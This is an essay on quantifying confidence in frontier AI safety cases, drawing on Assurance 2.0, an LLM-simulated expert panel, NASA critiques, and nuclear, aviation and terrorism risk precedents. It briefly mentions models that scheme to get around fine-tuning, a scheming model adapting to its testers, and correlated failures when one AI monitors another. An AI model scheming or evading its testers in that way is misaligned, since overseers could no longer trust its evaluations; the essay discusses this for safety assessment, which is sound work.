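The combined estimate depends more on the choice of formula than on anyone's confidence in the claims. A developer who can describe three overlapping arguments as independent adds almost ten percentage points to that estimate.

Bloomfield and Rushby would make the assumption of independence a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim, which can understate the result. In one of their examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5%. Someone who is only 90% confident that they are diverse enough gets 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little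 when confidence in the side-claim is low. But the figure is lower than the 95% from the tests alone, and the tests are no less convincing if the analysis adds nothing. Averaging the two possibilities, with weights of 90% and 10%, would give about 99%. The error here is cautious, but a regulator could easily miss an error that overstated confidence.

They conclude that multiplying the estimates was right after all for the seven-day claim, because each stage depends on the one before it and the estimates already assumed that the earlier stages had worked.

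### A panel of 50 simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available to estimate the probabilities that go into these formulas, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. Each simulated expert gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. This continued until the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, for at most five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers had changed less.

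The panel estimated probabilities for eight defeaters in a published template for a cyber safety case. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step in the argument. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the panel gave seven of the defeaters average probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave an average of 19% to the eighth, which was that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (further training meant to bring out their abilities). The standard deviations across the ten runs were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

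If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters before relying on such an argument, so this figure is not an assessment of any real safety case.

The small variation between runs, which they see as an advantage, lets outsiders check that a developer followed its stated procedure, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. A method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable, as NASA researchers had observed about an earlier generation of methods, but it would measure nothing. The 50 experts are also all one model with one set of training data. If that model is wrong about how companies behave under pressure, all 50 will probably share the error, and ten more runs will reproduce it. Giving weight to experts who stick to their answers, rather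 than to those who have been right as Cooke's method does, doesn't help either.

Barrett and colleagues checked the panel's calibration on 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers, all of which had appeared on Metaculus after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended that October, so it couldn't have memorized the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, who could draw on more than six months of later news. This is encouraging, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal since. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If the answer to 40% of the questions was yes, a forecaster who said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated.

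The defeaters also differ from Metaculus questions. For example, the panel rated "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" at 71%, but this claim has no deadline, and nobody will ever be able to mark it right or wrong. The word "may" arguably makes it certain to be true. The panel can therefore agree on 71% without anyone knowing which event the probability refers to.

### NASA's counterexamples

The NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined twelve methods from fifteen papers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors supported their method with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Only two collected other evidence. One ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other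 surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the example given by each method's inventor. They then changed the inputs to create an extreme case with an obvious sensible answer, but kept the inventor's weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame the result on their own choices. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three because the papers describing them contained no usable example.

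One of the nine methods, much like Lohn's triplets, gives each piece of evidence three scores for how sufficient, insufficient and uncertain it is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an imaginary system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs are supposed to show that engineers have eliminated the first 20 hazards, and an analysis and some tests that the last is very improbable. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence on hazard 20 very poor, scoring it 5% sufficient and 90% insufficient.

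| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on every hazard | 80.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Terrible evidence on hazard 20 | 76.5% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| The same, but with hazards 1 to 19 listed as one hazard | 7.9% | 5.3% | 86.8% |

The terrible evidence barely changes the overall scores because the other 19 results are good, and the argument still counts as acceptable under the method. Yet a single uncontrolled hazard can be enough to cause an accident. An AI safety case with 19 reassuring test results and one alarming result about biological weapons could also be rated acceptable.

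In the last version, the engineers changed only their list. The system's behavior and the evidence about it are the same, but the method now rejects the argument. A developer who knew this could improve its score by splitting its well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

Graydon and Holloway anticipated several defences of the methods. Defenders would need studies of how the methods perform in typical cases to show that they fail only in unusual ones. Defenders might also argue that there is no alternative, but a figure of unknown quality can mislead people more than a verbal judgement of equally unknown quality. Finally, they might argue that calculation is at least systematic, but a systematic method can still give the wrong answer.

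Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates anything until reviewers have judged the argument sound, and reviewers who saw the evidence on hazard 20 would send the case back. This answers that part of the example well. Their reply about splitting hazards is less convincing. They call the splitting contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally into parts and confidence in smaller parts would differ. In an example they discuss, two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and replacing the stronger claim with ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. A regulator could prevent this by weighting each claim by its share of the total risk, so that the ten new claims together count as much as the one they replaced, but somebody would have to estimate those shares.

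Bloomfield and Rushby also support their new method mainly with worked examples, which is what the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway originally objected to. They wanted to know whether different assessors would reach the same figure for one argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system would get similar figures, and whether systems with low figures had more accidents. Developers could test the first two on AI safety cases now. Practitioners will probably need such tests before they change their minds about quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom had a negative opinion of these methods and one a positive opinion.

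### Why Assurance 2.0 puts logic before numbers

Under Assurance 2.0, no one attaches probabilities until reviewers have checked the logic and the developer has dealt with any defeaters they find. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

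The seven-day claim shows why the order matters. One day, five days and one day add up to seven only if no time passes between the stages. Without the side-claim about delays, the conclusion could be false even if all three smaller claims were certain. Every formula in Bloomfield and Rushby's table would still give 100%, because the formulas combine only doubts about stated claims.

Reviewers still need subjective judgement to decide whether an argument is sound. They have to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to treat it as true, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold for this. Two reviewers with different thresholds could disagree about whether a case is sound, much as they might disagree about a probability. The advantage is that reviewers have to discuss particular steps and objections, which other people can check.

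The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues considered two doubts about the seven-day claim: new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past, and executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With their illustrative figures, refuting the first doubt would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. The developer should probably start with detection, even if 17% is far from the truth. Bloomfield and Rushby used a Bayesian network in a similar way. In their model, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if engineers first have to show that the specification is testable. They say they "plucked from the air" their probabilities, so neither result describes real software, but they did find a weak point worth investigating.

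The method's developers don't recommend using the figures to decide whether a system is safe enough. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about a software tool for Assurance 2.0, states that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby thought their earlier calculations were mainly suitable for less critical systems. A regulator who approved a frontier model because its safety case scored 95% would be using the method in a way its developers don't recommend, and for a highly critical system.

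More recent work moves further from a single score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a model should have to show that they understand the safety case by explaining it, reasoning with it, making predictions from it, challenging it and revising it. They would also have to list what they don't understand. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone. An official who could pass these tests would have a fair chance of noticing the missing side-claim about delays.

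### The chance that the argument is wrong

A regulator who is 95% confident in an argument still has to decide what to do about the other 5%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include it. They were writing partly about fears that particle colliders, such as the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When a scientist calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the scientist's argument is sound. If $s$ is the chance that the argument is sound, $r_1$ is the risk of disaster when it is and $r_2$ is the risk when it isn't, the full probability is

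$$s\times r_1+(1-s)\times r_2.$$

Suppose the risk of an attack is 0.1% if the developer's argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that it isn't, and that the risk in that case is 2%. The overall risk is

$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.02=0.00195,$$

or 0.195%. This is almost twice the developer's figure, and slightly more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

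The possibility that an argument is flawed matters more when the estimate it supports is smaller. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number, even if the physics behind it is correct.

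Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to get a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious errors is presumably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong: its theory, its model of the particular problem and its calculations. Even simple calculations are wrong surprisingly often. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, and in hospital studies about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. In an AI safety case, though, the calculations are probably the smallest concern. Reviewers have good reasons to doubt both the theory, which might be that an AI model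 that fails certain tests lacks the ability they measure, and the model of the problem, which might be a list of the stages of an attack.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate close to zero has very little room to fall. They also answer the objection that no estimate could ever be low enough because every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that both are wrong.

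Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in ten million as an illustration, and meeting it would take many independent arguments. If the risk is 2% when the safety argument fails, the chance of failure has to be below one in 200,000, even assuming no risk when the argument is sound. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, a developer would need five, and no two could share a weakness. Five arguments about one model, written by one company from overlapping tests, are unlikely to meet that condition.

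The hardest number to estimate is the 2%, which is how dangerous the model would be if the safety case were worthless. There is no base rate for that either. The overall risk would be 0.105% if this number were 0.2%, and about 1.1% if it were 20%. With a limit of 0.5%, the regulator would approve the model in the first case and refuse it in the second, although the developer's own estimate would be 0.1% in both. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same formula to allow for the chance that a safety case is wrong. A regulator who did so would need to ask the developer for all three numbers, and would do well to get the 2% from someone else.

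## What other regulators did with such estimates

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to overheat and melt its fuel. No commercial water-cooled reactor in the country had ever done so, so they had no base rate, much like a regulator who receives the developer's 0.1% estimate.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Until then, engineers had mostly worked without accident probabilities. They relied on cautious design, a set of accidents that each plant had to withstand, and several layers of protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. But the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The historian Thomas Wellock recounts in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

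The US Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to direct a study of the risk of reactor accidents. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over in January 1975 and published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American town or city.

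They got these figures using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to the parts that could have caused it. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the core melts only if two emergency pumps both fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, the core melts once in 10 million years. But suppose that one time in 1,000 something, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, disables both pumps together. The core then melts about once in 900,000 years, or 11 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the records of single pumps contain no information about it.

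A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that the danger was real. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once. The operators improvised another way to cool the reactor, and its core did not melt.

### The Lewis committee

Critics attacked the study, and a congressman complained about its executive summary. The commission responded by appointing a committee that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. They found that the team had too little data and had treated common-cause failures badly. It had also ignored operators'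 ability to improvise, which pushed the estimate up. The team's report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check a calculation.

People who knew the industry well disagreed even about whether the estimates were too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 1974, the regulatory staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor reviewed a draft and found the accident probabilities generally too pessimistic. An industry research institute later replied to the committee in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the figures were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

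When the committee wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length supports an upper bound of about 1% a year, and Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the committee, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the upper bound from operating experience. The AI developer has a bigger gap to explain, since its estimate is 0.1% and four years without an attack support a bound of 53%.

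Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that the final odds in a horse race are subjective and match the results remarkably well over the long run, because the people who set them have a lot of experience with racing. The example is good but doesn't help an AI developer much, because bettors see thousands of races and lose money when they are wrong. Even with that experience, economists have found, the odds are least reliable for long shots, which win less often than the betting implies. Where data were lacking, Lewis's committee wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and give at most an upper or lower bound.

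### What the commission kept

In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission accepted these findings (Hendrie 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and gave its staff instructions that an AI regulator could copy almost word for word. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs if they took the committee's criticisms into account, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who quoted the overall risk had to mention how uncertain it was, and how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below anything observed in practice.

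The original number seems to have done limited damage. A staff survey circulated by the commission's lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), found that many licensing documents mentioned the study but that it had played a substantive role in only a few. Three uses needed another look, including one in which staff had cited the study to support their view that a consultant's worry about backup power supplies was not urgent. The survey also raised the possibility that the figures had wrongly reassured people without leaving a trace in the files.

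Two months after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The study's most useful result was therefore its ranking of dangers, which the commission had neglected and which had received less attention than the overall probability.

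The accident revived interest in the method. Since 1995 the commission's policy has been to use risk assessment wherever methods and data support it, alongside its traditional engineering rules. It calls this "risk-informed" regulation and rejects "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions rest on the estimate alone. Under guidance from 1998, an operator who wants to make a change, such as testing a pump less often, estimates how much it would raise the annual probability of core damage. Staff will normally consider the change if the increase is below one in a million and normally won't if it is above one in 100,000. However small the increase, the operator also has to preserve the layers of protection and the safety margins.

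This is close to what Koessler and colleagues want for AI, but it still depends on the model behind the number. If an operator's model leaves out fires, a change that matters mainly in a fire will look harmless. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained that plants' risk studies assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed.

### Counting meltdowns

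Rasmussen's figure is one of the few such estimates that we can compare with events. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years predicts about one. Cores have melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

| What one counts | Core melts | Reactor-years (rough) | Observed rate |
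|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| American reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| American reactors since 1980 | 0 | 4,500 | None, with an upper bound of 1 in 1,500 |

If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of three or more independent accidents by now would be about 8%, so three accidents would be only weak evidence against that rate. The chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause, a tsunami that cut off the power, so a test of the prediction should not treat them as independent, though an estimate of how often reactors melt should count each one.

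The comparison also depends on which accidents are counted. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never studied, and leaving it out makes the prediction look more accurate. Including partial melts in early and experimental reactors roughly doubles the total and makes the prediction look worse. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record rules out the industry's predictions with high confidence, even after allowing for differences between regions and periods. Defenders can answer that reactors have improved because of these accidents. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000, which it expected to be safer.

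By most of these counts, the estimate was too low by a factor of three to five. That is respectable for an event that had never happened in the reactors it covered, and much better than NASA management's estimate for the space shuttle. It would still be a serious error for a regulator whose limit was one in 10,000. The record also provides no test of the one-in-a-million figure for 1,000 deaths, which people compared to the risk from meteors.

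An AI developer would have trouble estimating risk as well as Rasmussen's team did. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a plant may fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in open-ended environments. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, and knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt. The harms a frontier model could do don't all depend on one such event. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, a developer also wants the estimate to be low.

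### Why airliner software has no failure rate

American and European aviation rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. When the authorities derived this figure, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. The authorities wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed all the systems together to cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft and divided this limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

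Engineers can show that hardware meets such a target by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Software is different because a bug is present from the first day and the same input triggers it in every copy, so three computers running the same program will all make the same mistake when given that input.

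The authorities therefore don't ask for a software failure rate. The industry's standard, DO-178, assigns each program a level based on how bad a failure would be. Under the 2011 version, a program whose failure could destroy the aircraft has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work has to check the result. One objective requires tests showing that each condition in the code can change a decision by itself. DO-178 states that meeting a level does not imply any failure rate.

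*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, explains why a failure rate would be hard to defend by working out how long testing would take. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years, and one failure would mean starting again with the corrected program.

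Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together be very reliable. But in an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. A developer who proposes to use one AI model to monitor another has a similar problem, particularly if both models were trained on the same data.

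Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose somebody with no strong opinion beforehand watches a program run for $t$ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another $s$ hours is then roughly

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running the next 10,000 without one, and a chance of about one in 100,000 of running the next billion without one. An assessor can be more confident only by starting out more confident, for example because of a good development process or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence helped but found no way to use it to justify a claim of one in a billion. They recommended building systems that depend less on their software. Nuclear engineers have done something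 like this. International guidance for their industry suggests that nobody should claim a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 demands for a single software-based safety system, however good it is.

The argument applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, which is also software and also runs as many identical copies. The remedy is harder to apply, because a regulator that relies on the development process instead of a number has to know that the process is good. An inspector of flight software can check each line of code against a written requirement, and decades of flying suggest that software developed this way rarely fails catastrophically. Nobody can check a neural network that way, and no comparable record shows that any particular way of training one produces safe models.

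Even in aviation, the process checks only whether software does what its designers specified. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a program repeatedly pushed their noses down. The program worked as specified, but its designers had underestimated the danger of a faulty sensor activating it and had assumed that pilots would react within seconds.

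After the first crash, Federal Aviation Administration staff estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years, even if 99 crews out of 100 handled the problem correctly. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. When an estimate informs a decision but doesn't settle it, regulators can ignore an alarming figure or give too much weight to a reassuring one. A regulator could guard against this by deciding beforehand what level of estimated risk would take a system out of service unless someone gave written reasons to keep it running.

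### Probabilities for an attacker's choices

Terrorists might react to a regulator's assessment of them, which pumps and programs can't do. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of experts supplied subjective probabilities that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given pathogen, manage to acquire it, and so on. A computer model then multiplied these probabilities along an event tree and combined them with estimates of casualties.

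The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticized mathematical mistakes and models much more detailed than the data could support. Five members of the committee summarized their complaints in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Their main objection was that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes or broken valves, even though a terrorist looks for weak points and picks the plan most likely to work.

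A safeguard can be worth much less than a calculation suggests if it changes the probabilities used in that calculation. Suppose experts think a group has an 80% chance of using pathogen A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance of using pathogen B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 960. An AI developer then adds a safeguard that prevents 90% of the deaths from A and none of the deaths from B. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 240, a reduction of 75%. But a group that notices the safeguard will switch to B, and the toll then falls only to 800, a reduction of about 17%.

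Parnell and colleagues also gave a less convincing example. They said that if analysts had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, the analysts would have multiplied the small probabilities that the attackers would choose those buildings and those weapons, and dismissed the result as insignificant. But those analysts would have misread the result. Any one detailed plan is improbable, so a competent analyst adds up the probabilities of all the plans before deciding whether to worry.

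The committee recommended methods that calculate which attack would best achieve a terrorist's goals, given the defences, instead of asking experts how likely terrorists are to choose each attack. These methods can err if they assume that attackers are competent. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had earlier sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over part of the city, which a model based on that assumption would have missed. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which gave it some discretion over which ones to adopt.

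This case is the most similar to the developer's 0.1%, which also concerns an attack by people who can respond to safeguards. It suggests that a developer should report how its estimate would change if attackers knew about the safeguards and tried the next-best route. The AI case is more complicated because a scheming model could also adapt to the people testing it.

### A court on "unquantifiable" risks

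After 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried leaving out risks it could not estimate. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California wanted to store used fuel on the site, and a local group called Mothers for Peace asked the commission to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review. The commission refused, arguing partly that nobody could quantify the likelihood of an attack on a particular plant, so any analysis would be meaningless.

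In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found it unreasonable for the commission to leave the danger of an attack out of its analysis by calling it unquantifiable. The judges said that no law allowed this, and that an agency can study how attackers might strike and what would follow without knowing "the numeric probability of a specific attack". They also noted that the commission was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat at the time. They quoted the commission's own proposed policy from 1983, which recommended expert judgement where data were scarce, "either in the form of subjective numerical probability estimates or qualitative assessments".

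The commission had handled the threat of attack without using probabilities since 1977. It requires each plant to have a security plan against a "design basis threat", a description of an attack that specifies the attackers' number, training and weapons. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards to withstand a described team of attackers with a given budget, skill and amount of time. Someone would still have to decide how strong that team should be, based on a rough idea of what real attackers can do.

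The victory for Mothers for Peace was mostly procedural, because the judges ordered the commission to consider the risk but left the outcome open. The commission did so, again found no significant impact, and won when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The Third Circuit, a court of equal rank, rejected the 2006 ruling and held that the commission did not have to consider an airstrike on a plant in New Jersey, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about the scope of environmental reviews, so the 2006 case might come out differently today.

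The law at issue covers decisions by federal agencies, and a company usually doesn't need such a decision to release an AI model. But by the same reasoning, a regulator that excludes the developer's 0.1% estimate for lack of evidence can't then treat the chance of an attack as zero.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Since 2016 the US Treasury has asked insurers to calculate what they would have to pay after hypothetical terrorist attacks, for which it supplies coordinates and other details. This is part of a program, begun in 2002, in which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

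*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government do the same for AI. Officials would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurers would estimate the damage. The existing program costs $4–7 million a year and is mandatory for all but small insurers. Carpenter and his co-authors think the exercise would reveal countermeasures even if the loss estimates were poor.

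Insurers in the existing exercise estimate what a disaster would cost, without having to say how likely it is. This is more useful than it may sound. In one of the program's scenarios, an attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. If an AI disaster could do that much damage and releasing a model would bring benefits of $50 million, the break-even probability is

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{\$240\text{ billion}}\approx0.02\%.$$

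A regulator would then know that the developer's 0.1% risk was too high even if the estimate was accurate, at least if the scenario was that costly. It would also know that it didn't matter whether the risk was 0.1% or 1%.

Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. It's hard to see how it could do that if nobody asks the insurers how plausible the scenarios are. Putting a price of $240 billion on a vivid scenario might well frighten people more. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the theory, does have underwriters assign probabilities, and recommends that the underwriters be independent of the people who write the scenarios. Their probabilities would be as subjective as the developer's, but they would come from people who aren't seeking approval for a model.

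Insurers are good at this partly because they lose money when they are wrong. That incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that all pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are, and proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply it. Such a database would help with common failures but do little for an attack that has never happened.

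The insurers' exercise also works best when the damage has a clear boundary. Insurers know which buildings they cover near a crash site in Virginia. Carpenter and his co-authors concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so insurers might not know where to stop counting. *Dark Speculation* adds that people can't list all the harms AI might cause, and describes repeated scenario-writing as a way to reduce the number nobody has imagined. A developer's safety case could include such scenarios now, with a cost for each, and leave the probability blank where nobody has a basis for one.
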